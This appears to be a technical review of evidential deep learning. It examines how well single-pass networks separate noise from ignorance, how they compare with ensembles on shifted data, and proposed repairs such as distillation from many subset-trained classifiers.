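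Averaging the log loss over the pairs (μ, σ²), as many classification methods do with their own losses, also removes the tie. The averaged loss contains the term 1/(2ν), which shrinks to zero as ν goes to infinity, so the loss again favours a Dirac distribution, which expresses no epistemic uncertainty. In Jürgens and colleagues' experiment, the distribution of the mean visibly narrowed towards a Dirac distribution.

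The error-scaled penalty also depends on the unit of measurement. Converting metres to kilometres divides the error, and therefore the penalty, by a thousand, but only adds a constant to the data term. Setting λ to 0.01 for distances in metres is therefore equivalent to setting it to 10 for distances in kilometres. Amini and colleagues list the tuning of λ among their method's main limitations. They report that λ = 0 gives overconfident estimates and that a high λ inflates the uncertainty.

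### The same problem for classes and counts

Theorem 3.2 of Jürgens and colleagues concerns whether the averaged prediction determines the second-order distribution from which it is computed, when the loss scores only that prediction and has no regulariser.

- **Dirichlet distributions, for classes.** It does not. The parameters (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) give the same class probabilities.
- **Normal-inverse-gamma distributions, for continuous quantities.** It does not, because of the trade-off between ν and β.
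- **Gamma distributions, for counts.** It does. Here the second-order distribution describes the unknown rate of a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts. The averaged prediction is a negative binomial distribution, and each of these corresponds to exactly one gamma distribution.

Even in the gamma case, the epistemic estimate need not measure ignorance. Suppose the number of vehicles per image follows a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. A Poisson distribution with a known rate of 4 would have a variance of only 4, so the best-fitting gamma distribution accounts for the rest by giving the rate a variance of 8, even with unlimited data. The extra variance comes from the traffic itself, but it appears in the network's output as uncertainty about the rate. Jürgens and colleagues therefore call the epistemic estimate arbitrary in this case too.

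They add that with Dirichlet and normal-inverse-gamma distributions, a regulariser can select among solutions that fit equally well. With gamma distributions there is only one best fit, so any regulariser that moves the solution makes the fit worse.

Ordinary classifiers have a similar redundancy, since adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fixing the scores of one class removes this redundancy harmlessly. Jürgens and colleagues note that doing the same in an evidential classifier would fix the epistemic uncertainty in advance.

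The ambiguity also appears in trained networks. Jürgens and colleagues repeated their 40-run experiment with regression networks, and the parameters again varied widely from run to run when the loss depended only on the averaged prediction.

### Why the method seems to work

Amini and colleagues nevertheless reported that their evidential network had the best log loss, or tied for it, on nine small regression benchmarks. It took about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 for an ensemble of five. When they trained networks to estimate the depth of every pixel in indoor photographs, the evidential network's calibration error (the gap between its confidence levels and the observed frequencies) was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout.

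Neither log loss nor a calibration test checks the split between noise and ignorance. Log loss depends only on the Student-t distribution, which is the same in every row of the first table. A calibration test checks how often measured values fall inside predicted intervals. Measured values include noise, so passing the test requires a good estimate of the total spread, not of how it divides into noise and ignorance.

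Meinert and colleagues examined the split by repeating a test from the original paper. They trained 50 small networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³ between −4 and 4, with added noise of standard deviation 3. As in the original paper, epistemic uncertainty was high outside the training range. But the aleatoric estimate, which should have been 3 everywhere, formed a hump that peaked at roughly 0.7.

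The width of the Student-t distribution was close to the correct 3, so the networks had learned the total spread but divided it wrongly between noise and ignorance. In these runs α was about 2. Together these figures imply a ν of about 0.03 at the peak, so the networks attributed about 97% of the variance to ignorance in a region full of data. The penalty pushes the estimates in this direction. Jiménez and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a model's bias raises the aleatoric estimate and lowers the epistemic one.

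They argue that the results look sensible because ν reflects how quickly the network learned. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error. Where the network fits the curve slowly, errors stay large for longer and ν falls further. The push weakens as the fit improves, so the errors of the first few epochs largely determine the final ν. The cubic test probably makes ν look like a better measure of uncertainty than it is. The curve is steepest at the two ends of the training range, right beside the regions without data, so slow learning and missing data are likely to coincide.

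The loss is lowest when ν is zero, but ν doesn't fall that far during training. When Meinert and colleagues tried a simpler loss in which ν appeared only in the penalty, the optimiser quickly drove it to zero, even for very small λ. In evidential regression, ν also affects the width of the Student-t distribution, so it cannot fall freely until the network has learned the right width. After that, ν and β can shrink together without harming the fit, but by then the errors are small, so the penalty pushes ν down only weakly. The redundancy that makes the outputs ambiguous thus also slows training enough to preserve useful differences in ν. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on when training stops.

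Meinert and colleagues then reran the depth experiment with the original code, changing only the formula that turns the outputs into an uncertainty. The published epistemic estimate nearly coincided with the width of the Student-t distribution. The formulas give roughly this result whenever ν is small, because almost all of the variance then counts as epistemic.

They also trained a network with the ordinary log loss for a normal distribution and no evidential part. After 26,000 training steps, its standard deviation was well calibrated. After 45,000, it was less well calibrated but better at separating indoor photographs from outdoor driving scenes. They suspect that a similar shift explains the detection results of evidential regression, though they call their account of this complex dataset speculation.

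### The proposed change

Meinert and colleagues propose instead using the width of the Student-t distribution as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as the epistemic one. They also divide the error in the penalty by that width, so that a large error counts for less where the data are noisy. This also makes the penalty independent of the unit of measurement.

On the cubic test, scaling the error made no significant difference, as expected, because the noise is the same everywhere. A second test therefore used a flat line with one very narrow pulse in the middle and noise ten times larger to the right of the pulse than to the left. The network could not fit the pulse, so epistemic uncertainty should have risen equally on both sides of it. With the original penalty, the epistemic estimate included some of the noise on the right. A loss that scaled the error and replaced the Student-t distribution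 with a normal one gave a symmetric epistemic estimate and a better aleatoric one. On the cubic test, however, this loss's results varied much more between runs.

The change does not solve the underlying problem, because for any given estimate of the noise, the new loss is still lowest when ν is zero. On the depth images, 1/√ν was less helpful than the epistemic estimate it was meant to replace. Meinert and colleagues say that they cannot deliver what the original paper promised, and they advise practitioners to treat deep evidential regression as a heuristic and validate its predictions carefully.

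### Whether a heuristic is enough

They also offer the best defence of the method. If high uncertainty only causes the system to reject a prediction and hand over to a human, the exact number matters less, and a heuristic that needs no out-of-distribution training examples is "still highly valuable". The split between noise and ignorance may not matter for that use either, because an operator can choose which predictions to refer by ranking them by total width, which the training data do determine for familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, both the width and the split depend on how the network extrapolates.

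Kulkarni and Reddy (2026), in *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, provide some support for this defence. They estimated the directions of vehicles from simulated radar signals and tested whether a score could pick out degraded inputs, some with missing receiver channels. The AUROC was 0.974 to 0.991 for an evidential network and 0.941 to 0.959 for an ensemble of three. However, the score combined the predicted spread with the actual error in the angle, which a radar in use would not know, so the result is little evidence about ranking by uncertainty alone. In normal conditions the evidential network was also less accurate, placing 68% of single targets within five degrees against 87% for the ensemble, and it reported wider uncertainty. Part of that gap may come from the ensemble's use of a distribution designed for angles. *Adapting Evidential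 Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) also favours a single evidential model over a five-member ensemble on its smallest dataset.

The particle-physics study shows when the choice of tie-breaker starts to matter. Its networks learned to replace a slow calculation of how likely a particular collision is, using a dataset of 1.1 million simulated collisions. On clean data, the error-scaled penalty and the fixed ratio gave almost the same accuracy, and the β/(α − 1) estimate was well calibrated under both. It was also much larger than the epistemic estimate, although the data contained no noise. This is not a mistake under the study's definition, which includes the limits of the network itself in β/(α − 1). But anyone who read β/(α − 1) as noise in the data would overestimate the noise, the opposite of the error in the cubic test, even though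 both experiments used the same penalty with λ = 0.01. A plausible reason is that the errors here were tiny, so the penalty hardly pushed ν down.

The researchers then added noise to the collisions in one narrow energy range. The error-scaled penalty gave "significantly worse" results than the fixed ratio. Networks with the fixed ratio located noise of 1% and 10% correctly but blurred the edges of the noisy range at 0.1%. They also misjudged the amount of noise when the range was very narrow. An ensemble traced the noisy range almost perfectly in nearly all these tests.

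The defence is weaker still when the epistemic variance enters a further calculation. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, uses this variance to set the weight of a learned guess about the image relative to the scanner's measurements. The paper calls the evidential outputs "operational" quantities, to be justified by calibration, by their correlation with errors and by the quality of the final image. These are reasonable tests of the whole system, but the epistemic variances in the first table differ by a factor of ten for the same fit, and a difference that large would change the weighting.

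*PEEL* (Wang, 2026) resolves the ambiguity with an extra measurement, again for CT scans. A network first learns only the three numbers that the data determine. Wang then simulates the same scan many times with fresh noise, measures how much the reconstruction varies, and trains a small additional part of the network to predict that variance from a single scan. The remaining parameters follow by algebra. In the distance example, a measured noise variance of 0.5 would leave an epistemic variance of 1.5 and give ν = 1/3.

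On 30 simulated objects at five radiation doses, the rank correlation between the predicted noise variance and a reference from 400 repeated scans was between 0.83 and 0.95. The predictions were less accurate in size than in rank order. Wang ran the experiment once, on small synthetic images similar to the training data, and had no true value to check the epistemic part against. That part is what remains after the subtraction, so it can include image detail that the noise has destroyed and that more training could not recover.

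## How evidential networks compare with ensembles on shifted data

An evidential network's uncertainty can be useful even if its absolute size is arbitrary, as long as it rises when the network is likely to be wrong. Critics of EDL generally expect ensembles to do this better under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from its training data. Published comparisons mostly find that ensembles are better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, though often by small margins. Evidential networks often score higher at detecting their own mistakes.

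### Three different tasks

Comparisons under shift mix up three tasks. The first is to give calibrated probabilities on degraded inputs, so that a classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which researchers score by AUROC. The third is to decide which predictions to withhold and pass to a human, and the natural measure is accuracy on the remaining predictions.

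When a network withholds its most uncertain predictions, the number of errors that remain depends on its accuracy as well as the quality of its uncertainty score. Suppose two networks each classify 1,000 pictures and withhold the 100 predictions with the highest uncertainty. Network A makes 250 mistakes and withholds 80 of them, while network B makes 200 and withholds 60. A withholds a larger share of its mistakes (32% against 30%), but a user would be better off with B, because 140 of its 900 remaining predictions are wrong, against 170 for A.

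Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, treat these tasks separately. They compared nineteen methods, including the 2018 evidential network, a posterior network, a deep ensemble of five and Monte Carlo dropout. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-50 with each method for 50 epochs and repeated each run five times. Their shifted data was ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures degraded by blur, noise, fog, snow and other corruptions at five levels of severity. They repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10.

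Two details of the set-up affect how to read the results. A second-order distribution must be reduced to one number before it can be used to rank inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of doing this and reported the best one for each method and task, so an ensemble's score in this benchmark does not necessarily measure disagreement among its members. They also capped the penalty weight λ at 0.001. The penalty grows with the number of classes, so the 2018 value of 1 stopped the evidential network from learning on ImageNet.

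### Catching mistakes and withholding predictions

On ImageNet, most methods were about equally good at assigning higher uncertainty to wrong predictions than to right ones, with an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier's. The two evidential methods were considerably better, and they remained better on corrupted images at every severity level.

The evidential methods lost their lead when Mucsányi and colleagues measured accuracy after withholding, averaging the accuracy of the remaining predictions over every possible share withheld. Nearly every method scored above 0.91, most of them within 0.03 of each other. The evidential methods fell behind because they were less accurate to begin with, like network A in the example above. When the researchers compared networks of similar accuracy, the evidential methods also lost their advantage at catching errors.

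How the researchers tuned the methods may have widened both gaps. They chose each method's settings by how well it ranked its own errors on validation data, not by its accuracy. Evidential training has an extra setting, λ, that can improve one while worsening the other, so this choice could lead to good ranking but lower accuracy.

A study from particle physics finds a similar trade-off. Khot, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification*, trained networks to identify the kind of particle that produced a jet, a spray of debris from a collision. On three simulated datasets, they compared evidential networks trained with the 2018 loss against an ensemble of ten networks and against dropout with ten passes. Each entry below gives the accuracy, followed by the AUROC for ranking misclassified jets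 above correctly classified ones. The weight λ rises to the stated value over the first ten epochs.

| Method | TopData (2 classes) | JetNet (5 classes) | JetClass (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, λ = 0.1 | 93.7%, 0.902 | 79.9%, 0.811 | 79.2%, 0.842 |
| Evidential, λ = 1 | 93.7%, 0.904 | 79.0%, 0.822 | 77.6%, 0.847 |
| Ensemble of ten | 93.7%, 0.890 | 80.6%, 0.772 | 80.5%, 0.782 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 93.3%, 0.887 | 79.7%, 0.743 | 79.3%, 0.745 |

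These jets come from the same source as the training data, so the table doesn't measure performance on shifted data. It does show that the evidential networks make slightly more errors than the ensemble, but their uncertainty scores flag more of those errors. Here the better ranking by uncertainty may outweigh the lost accuracy. If the uncertainty scores of right and wrong predictions followed bell curves of equal width, withholding predictions for the most uncertain fifth of the JetClass jets would leave the evidential network with λ = 0.1 about 89% accurate and the ensemble about 88%. This is a rough calculation from the table, not a result Khot and colleagues report.

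The comparison also disadvantages the ensemble. Khot and colleagues measured the ensemble's uncertainty as the largest standard deviation of any class probability across its ten networks, which captures only their disagreement. If all ten networks give a jet a 50% chance of coming from a quark and a 50% chance of coming from a gluon, the measured uncertainty is zero, although half of such predictions will be wrong. Quark and gluon jets are hard to tell apart, so this case must be common in JetNet. Vacuity under the 2018 loss does reflect this ambiguity, because at λ = 1 it rises with noise in the labels. This helps it detect mistakes, although a measure of ignorance should not respond to label noise.

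Other results suggest that the choice of score matters a great deal here. On ImageNet, disagreement was among the worst scores for ranking a deep ensemble's errors. For an evidential network that Khot and colleagues trained on JetNet with λ = 0, vacuity gave an AUROC of 0.550, barely better than guessing, while the summed standard deviations of the class probabilities, computed from the same Dirichlet, gave 0.792. Scoring the ensemble by the entropy of its average prediction might well have closed much of the gap in the table.

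### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Ensembles do better at detecting OOD inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues mixed clean and corrupted ImageNet images in equal numbers and tested whether each method gave the corrupted ones higher uncertainty. At severity two, which cut accuracy by 27%, the best method was a specialised detector trained on corruptions of that severity. From severity three upwards, the two best methods were the deep ensemble and a shallow ensemble, which is a single network with several output heads on a shared body. At severities four and five, the specialised detector did worse than an ordinary classifier, which suggests that detectors tuned to one kind of shift may do poorly on others.

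Little of this success comes from disagreement among the ensemble's members, which is supposed to represent its epistemic uncertainty. When the researchers scored the shallow ensemble by mutual information, which measures this disagreement, its detection at severity two fell to the level of an ordinary classifier. Across the methods, the aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted pictures. The result favours ensembles as detectors, but it does not support the theory that critics of EDL use to explain why ensembles should perform better.

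Showing a network a class it has never seen is a harder test than corrupting images of familiar classes. Khot and colleagues ran this test by leaving some kinds of jet out of JetNet's training data. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the unseen kinds from the familiar ones, with vacuity as the evidential score.

| Method | Top-quark jets unseen | W and Z boson jets unseen | All three unseen |
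|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, λ = 0 | 0.380 | 0.824 | 0.386 |
| Evidential, λ = 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.713 |
| Evidential, λ = 0.6 | 0.756 | 0.690 | 0.714 |
| Evidential, λ = 1 | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.690 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 0.656 | 0.717 | 0.693 |

The ensemble beats every evidential network that has a penalty, by between 0.01 and 0.04 when using the best value in each evidential column. However, one ensemble entry was probably copied by mistake, because the published ensemble results for the last two columns are identical, including an accuracy of 0.824, while every other network in the last column has an accuracy of about 0.835.

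Khot and colleagues attribute the evidential networks' difficulty to the hard-to-separate jets. Vacuity was high for most unseen jets, as intended, but also for many ordinary quark and gluon jets. When both groups get the same high score, vacuity cannot distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one that is hard to classify. High vacuity on hard-to-classify jets therefore makes unseen jets harder to detect, although it helped the network catch mistakes. This confusion may do no harm in a system that refers both kinds of input to a human, but it would mislead an engineer who used vacuity to decide which new classes to collect data on.

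The results for λ = 0 are erratic. An AUROC of 0.380 means that unseen top-quark jets usually got more evidence than familiar jets, yet the same setting gave the highest score in the table when the W and Z jets were left out of training. Khot and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the vacuities all lie in a narrow range near zero, but a narrow range does not by itself affect AUROC. A likelier explanation is that the unpenalised loss does not limit total evidence, so whether an unseen jet gets more or less evidence than a familiar one depends on which learned features it happens to share.

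Evidential regression can also underestimate uncertainty on shifted data. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* describes cases where the network's epistemic uncertainty was low for unfamiliar molecules. The paper's proposed method uses this uncertainty to set the size of its correction to each prediction, so in these cases it made its smallest corrections where large ones were most needed.

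### Probabilities on degraded inputs

Neither approach is consistently better calibrated. When Mucsányi and colleagues applied mild corruption to ImageNet, the evidential network and the shallow ensemble both became better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of corruption made the calibration of the shallow ensemble and the ordinary classifier much worse.

Better calibration under corruption can result from underconfidence on clean data. If a network has an average confidence of 60% and is right 75% of the time, a corruption that cuts its accuracy to 65% but leaves its confidence unchanged shrinks the gap from 15 points to 5 without improving anything. EDL makes this underconfidence more likely when there are many classes, because each class starts with a prior value of 1. With 1,000 classes, a network that has 1,000 units of evidence for "truck" and none for anything else gives "truck"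 a probability of only 1,001/2,000, or about 50%.

A stricter test treats the network's confidence as a forecast of whether its prediction is correct and scores that forecast by log loss. On this test, the evidential network was best on ImageNet at every severity, while the deep ensemble was best on CIFAR-10 in all but one condition. The score measures only how well each network's confidence predicts its own errors, so a less accurate network is not directly penalised for making more of them.

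This reversal is typical of the benchmark. For nine of its thirteen measures, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less, and for OOD detection the correlation was 0.37. Much of the published evidence about EDL comes from CIFAR-10 and smaller datasets, so it is a poor guide to which method would work best on a larger problem. As accuracy fell on corrupted images, errors became harder to detect on CIFAR-10 but stayed almost as easy to detect on ImageNet, even when accuracy dropped below 25%. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's wider coverage of natural images may explain the difference.

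Ensembles are not reliably calibrated under shift either. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in four ways, none of them evidential. They tested it on clean images, on images with the strongest level of corruption, and on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
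|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.888 |

The deep ensemble had the lowest calibration error in both conditions, but corruption multiplied that error by about thirty, so its calibration on clean images was a poor guide to its calibration on corrupted ones. If all of the error was overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence on corrupted images was about 78%, while its accuracy was 57.5%.

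The ensemble's members disagreed more on shifted data, with average mutual information rising from 0.037 on clean pictures to 0.176 on corrupted ones and 0.277 on house numbers. The averaged probabilities stayed overconfident, so an engineer monitoring disagreement would have had a warning that the probabilities alone did not give.

BatchEnsemble is designed to provide these benefits with nearly the same resources as one network. All its members share one set of weights, and each member rescales the rows and columns of every weight matrix by its own factors. For a 512 by 512 matrix, a full ensemble of four needs about a million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs the original 262,144 and another 4,096 for the factors. The members turned out to be nearly identical. Their mutual information was only 0.008 on corrupted images, and in a separate test with four members on handwritten digits, Zamyatin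 and colleagues found that the members' weights and predictions almost coincided.

The original BatchEnsemble paper reported stronger results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the earlier experiments using bigger networks and training them for several times as long. Their finding is therefore limited to small networks with short training, but it shows that a method can nominally have several members and still provide almost none of the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful.

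Evidential regression also has calibration problems. In the molecular study, which predicts numerical properties on 16 datasets, the evidential networks' 90% intervals contained the measured value only 41% to 53% of the time on three of the datasets. The test molecules in those three datasets were a random sample from the same collection as the training molecules, so the overconfidence appeared without any deliberate shift. Monte Carlo dropout was worse on 13 of the 16 datasets, with coverage as low as 9%. The researchers kept λ at 0.01 throughout and report that adjusting it can correct the overconfidence, but this again makes the size of the uncertainty depend on λ.

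### Whether either method separates noise from ignorance

Supporters of EDL and of ensembles hope to report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Neither method separated them in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, which used the standard split into mutual information (epistemic) and average entropy (aleatoric). On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two measures was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce a distribution over class probabilities, including the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Inputs with high values on one measure tended to have high values on the other, so reporting both added little information.

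Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is expected, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the training data. To estimate how much, the researchers compared the methods' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human labellers and found correlations of at most 0.45. They also compared the specialised OOD detector's score with the entropy of an ordinary classifier and found a correlation of only 0.15. The detector's score was unrelated to human disagreement, while the classifier's entropy tracked it about as well as any method did. Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty with separate tools therefore worked better than deriving both from one distribution.

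Theory predicts that evidential networks will fail to separate model uncertainty from data noise. Under the log loss with a penalty on all the evidence, the ideal Dirichlet's parameters have the same total for every familiar input, so its width, which represents model uncertainty, and its noise estimate both depend only on the class probabilities. With two classes, both are highest when the probabilities are 50/50 and fall as the probabilities approach certainty, so their rank correlation is exactly 1. The benchmark used the 2018 loss, for which this argument is not exact, but the measured correlation for the evidential network on CIFAR-10 was still 0.9993.

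One of the benchmark's smaller experiments counts in EDL's favour. Mucsányi and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10's training set. From 10% to 100%, average mutual information fell from 0.296 to 0.083 for the evidential network and from 0.161 to 0.037 for the deep ensemble. Shen and colleagues had found an almost flat curve for evidential networks on the same dataset.

The two results need not conflict. The flat curve follows from a loss that penalises all the evidence, while the 2018 loss lets evidence for the true class keep growing throughout training. Ten times the data also means ten times as many training steps, so longer training, rather than the amount of data itself, may have reduced the network's uncertainty. Its estimate of noise also fell, from 1.70 to 0.72, although more data cannot make the pictures less ambiguous. The posterior network's result is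 harder to explain, because the theorem of Shen and colleagues covers its loss, yet its mutual information fell from 0.008 to 0.001. That network multiplies its density estimate by the number of training examples in each class, which may have had some effect before training reached the optimum.

### Total evidence as an energy score

If an evidential network's uncertainty does not measure ignorance, something else must explain its moderate success at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues explain this success by comparing the network with another kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, based on a quantity called energy.

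An ordinary classifier exponentiates its raw scores and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Exponentiated scores of (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) give the same probabilities, so the classifier's training on labels leaves the sum free. An energy-based detector puts this freedom to use. It defines the energy of an input as

Energy = −ln(sum of the exponentiated scores)

which is −2.5 for the smaller set of scores and −4.8 for the larger. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the energy of familiar inputs below one threshold and the energy of example OOD inputs above another. At test time, high energy marks an input as unfamiliar.

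An evidential network does nearly the same thing as the energy-based detector, but with its Dirichlet parameters in place of the exponentiated scores. Training pulls the sum of these parameters, S, towards K + 1/λ on familiar inputs, where K is the number of classes. On OOD inputs, the network is meant to output the flat Dirichlet, for which S = K. If the energy is defined as −ln S, these two targets become the detector's two thresholds. Vacuity is K/S, so it rises and falls with this energy, and ranking inputs by either gives the same AUROC.

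On this view, the Dirichlet is a convenient way to write down a detector's score. It doesn't require S to count observations or the spread of the distribution to describe anyone's knowledge. It also explains how a method can do well on benchmarks while failing every test of faithful uncertainty, since a detector only has to rank inputs correctly.

The analogy holds fully only for prior networks, which train on OOD examples. Belief matching and posterior networks have a loss term that raises evidence on familiar inputs but none that lowers it on unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues found that the missing term mattered less than one might expect, since prior networks had no clear advantage over belief matching on real images and their results were sensitive to the choice of architecture. Posterior networks had no clear advantage either, which Shen and colleagues attribute to density models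 that can work poorly even on inputs with a moderate number of dimensions.

### The sweep of λ

If the energy account is right, lowering λ should improve detection because it widens the gap between the two targets. For ten classes, the target sum of the Dirichlet parameters for familiar inputs is 20 at λ = 0.1 and 10,010 at λ = 0.0001, compared with 10 for a flat Dirichlet.

Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with λ at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and tested them on four sets of unfamiliar pictures: house numbers, clothing, small photographs of other objects, and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Smaller values of λ gave better detection, as measured by average AUROC. AUROC doesn't directly depend on the size of the gap between the targets for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the gap matters because networks miss their targets by varying amounts. When the targets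 are 20 and 10, a modest error can put a familiar input below an unfamiliar one, while targets of 10,010 and 10 leave far more room for error.

This result is awkward to reconcile with interpreting λ as a statement of belief. In the Bayesian account of evidential training, each label counts as 1/λ observations. At λ = 1, a single picture labelled "truck" adds 1 to the parameter for trucks, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. At λ = 0.0001, it adds 10,000, as if the network had seen 10,000 such pictures. The networks that best detected unfamiliar inputs were therefore trained towards the least defensible beliefs about inputs they knew.

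A defender could reply that generalised Bayesian methods allow this weight to differ from 1, and that an engineer may legitimately tune it. Liu and colleagues take roughly that position in their 2026 derivation. This keeps the formalism valid, but vacuity can then no longer be interpreted as a belief based on the training data alone. If an engineer picks λ because it separates photographs from house numbers, the resulting vacuity depends on how the detector was tuned, and tuning on different unfamiliar pictures could produce a different "belief" from the same training data.

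This happened in the jet study. Of the four values tabulated earlier for unseen jets, λ = 0.6 was best when top-quark jets were missing and λ = 0 was best when W and Z jets were missing, so a smaller λ is not always better. Khot and colleagues used the 2018 loss, which has no fixed target for evidence on the true class, so reducing λ does not move familiar inputs towards a definite higher total. Removing the penalty is also different from making it small, because even a small penalty fixes a target that disappears at λ = 0. Khot and colleagues recommend a small but non-zero weight, chosen so that the AUROC improves clearly while accuracy stays close to its value at λ = 0.

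This kind of tuning requires examples of the inputs to be detected, or similar ones. A setting that works for house numbers may not work for an unfamiliar vehicle, just as the ImageNet detector tuned to one severity of corruption no longer performed best at the next.

### Inputs altered on purpose

Unlike fog or sensor noise, adversarial changes to an input are designed to make the network fail. Sensoy and colleagues presented resistance to such changes as one of the main strengths of their 2018 network. They compared several methods on digits and small photographs altered by increasing amounts. All the methods lost accuracy, and dropout kept the most on digits. But dropout stayed confident in its wrong answers, while the evidential network's predictions moved towards an even spread over the classes. Sensoy and colleagues concluded that their network offered a good balance because its mistakes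 came with high uncertainty.

That experiment considered an attacker who tries to change the predicted class but ignores the uncertainty. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) examined a harder case, in which the attack may also target the uncertainty estimate. It covered several families of Dirichlet networks, including the 2018 evidential network, prior networks and posterior networks.

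Kopetzki and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates were not robust on any of three tasks. On altered inputs, the estimates no longer reliably indicated which predictions were correct. They were also not a reliable way to detect that someone had altered an input. Finally, they no longer reliably distinguished familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, because alterations could make either kind look like the other.

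The two papers are compatible because they assume different attackers. The 2018 result shows that uncertainty often rises when the attacker does not try to manipulate it. A system that passes suspicious inputs to a human gives attackers a reason to manipulate uncertainty, so the 2021 result is the relevant one. In that setting, an input with falsely low uncertainty never reaches the reviewer, and a flood of ordinary inputs with falsely high uncertainty can leave the reviewer no time for the ones that need attention.

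Kopetzki and colleagues also tested defences. Training on altered examples helped only slightly. Smoothing, which takes the median output over many randomly perturbed copies of each input, made the estimates considerably more robust. But it requires many forward passes per input, which removes the computational saving that is the main reason to choose an evidential network over an ensemble.

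## Repairs that keep a single pass

Unlike smoothing, several proposed repairs keep the single pass. They change the training, add a second model that runs beside the classifier, or change the form of the output. The critics' main complaint is that the penalty weight λ sets the ideal amount of evidence, so the question for each repair is what sets that amount instead.

### Distilling a hundred networks into one

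Shen and colleagues trace the fault to a missing source of randomness. An evidential network has a single best set of weights, and nothing in its training shows how its answer would have changed with different data. The loss has to supply an artificial target for the Dirichlet instead. Shen and colleagues therefore use many networks during training and only one afterwards:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each with 80% of the pictures.
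2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Run all 100 classifiers on every training picture, which gives 100 probability lists per picture.
4. Train one Dirichlet network, the student, to make those lists as probable as possible.

The loss in the last step is

Loss = −Σᵢ Σⱼ ln Dir(pᵢⱼ; α(xᵢ))

where pᵢⱼ is the list from classifier j for picture i, and α(xᵢ) stands for the student's parameters for that picture. There is no λ in it. The width of the Dirichlet comes from the disagreement among the classifiers, or teachers. Suppose that in a two-class problem the teachers' probabilities for "truck" average 0.7. If their standard deviation is 0.05, the best parameters are roughly (58, 25), and if it is 0.15 they are roughly (5.8, 2.5). To keep training stable, Shen and colleagues also divide the raw scores by a "temperature" that starts at 5 and falls to 1, which makes the early lists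 flatter.

The procedure does have a hand-set number of its own, the share of pictures in each subset, and a coin shows what it does. Across fresh samples of N tosses, the share of heads has a variance of v/N, where v is the variance of a single toss. Across subsets that each contain a fraction f of one sample, the variance is

(v/N) × (1 − f)/f

At f = 0.8 this is a quarter of the right value, and at f = 0.5 it is exactly right. Shen and colleagues call their method a bootstrap, but the classical bootstrap draws N items with replacement and gets v/N without having to choose f. The distortion is mild compared with that of λ, because the spread still shrinks at the proper rate as N grows. With neural networks the factor of a quarter will not hold exactly, because random starting weights add further disagreement.

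### How the student performed

After showing that the student's uncertainty falls as the training set grows, Shen and colleagues compared the student with six evidential methods that learn from labels and two earlier distillation methods. One of those two distils an ensemble whose members all train on the full dataset, and the other distils 100 dropout passes through a single network.

The detection column below gives the average AUROC over the four sets of unfamiliar pictures used in their sweep of λ, with mutual information as the score. The mistake columns give the AUROC for ranking wrong predictions above right ones, with the highest class probability as the score.

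| Method | Detection, CIFAR-10 | Mistakes, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Mistakes, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 0.760 | 0.866 | 57.9% | 0.818 |
| Belief matching | 0.943 | 0.900 | 54.3% | 0.826 |
| Posterior network | 0.918 | 0.892 | 58.0% | 0.826 |
| Natural posterior network | 0.200 | 0.864 | 56.0% | 0.822 |
| 2018 evidential network | 0.929 | 0.897 | 62.9% | 0.849 |
| Fisher-information variant | 0.899 | 0.904 | 55.9% | 0.861 |
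| Distilled ensemble | 0.933 | 0.896 | 65.0% | 0.853 |
| Distilled dropout | 0.878 | 0.893 | 61.0% | 0.844 |
| Distilled subsets | 0.949 | 0.902 | 65.4% | 0.857 |

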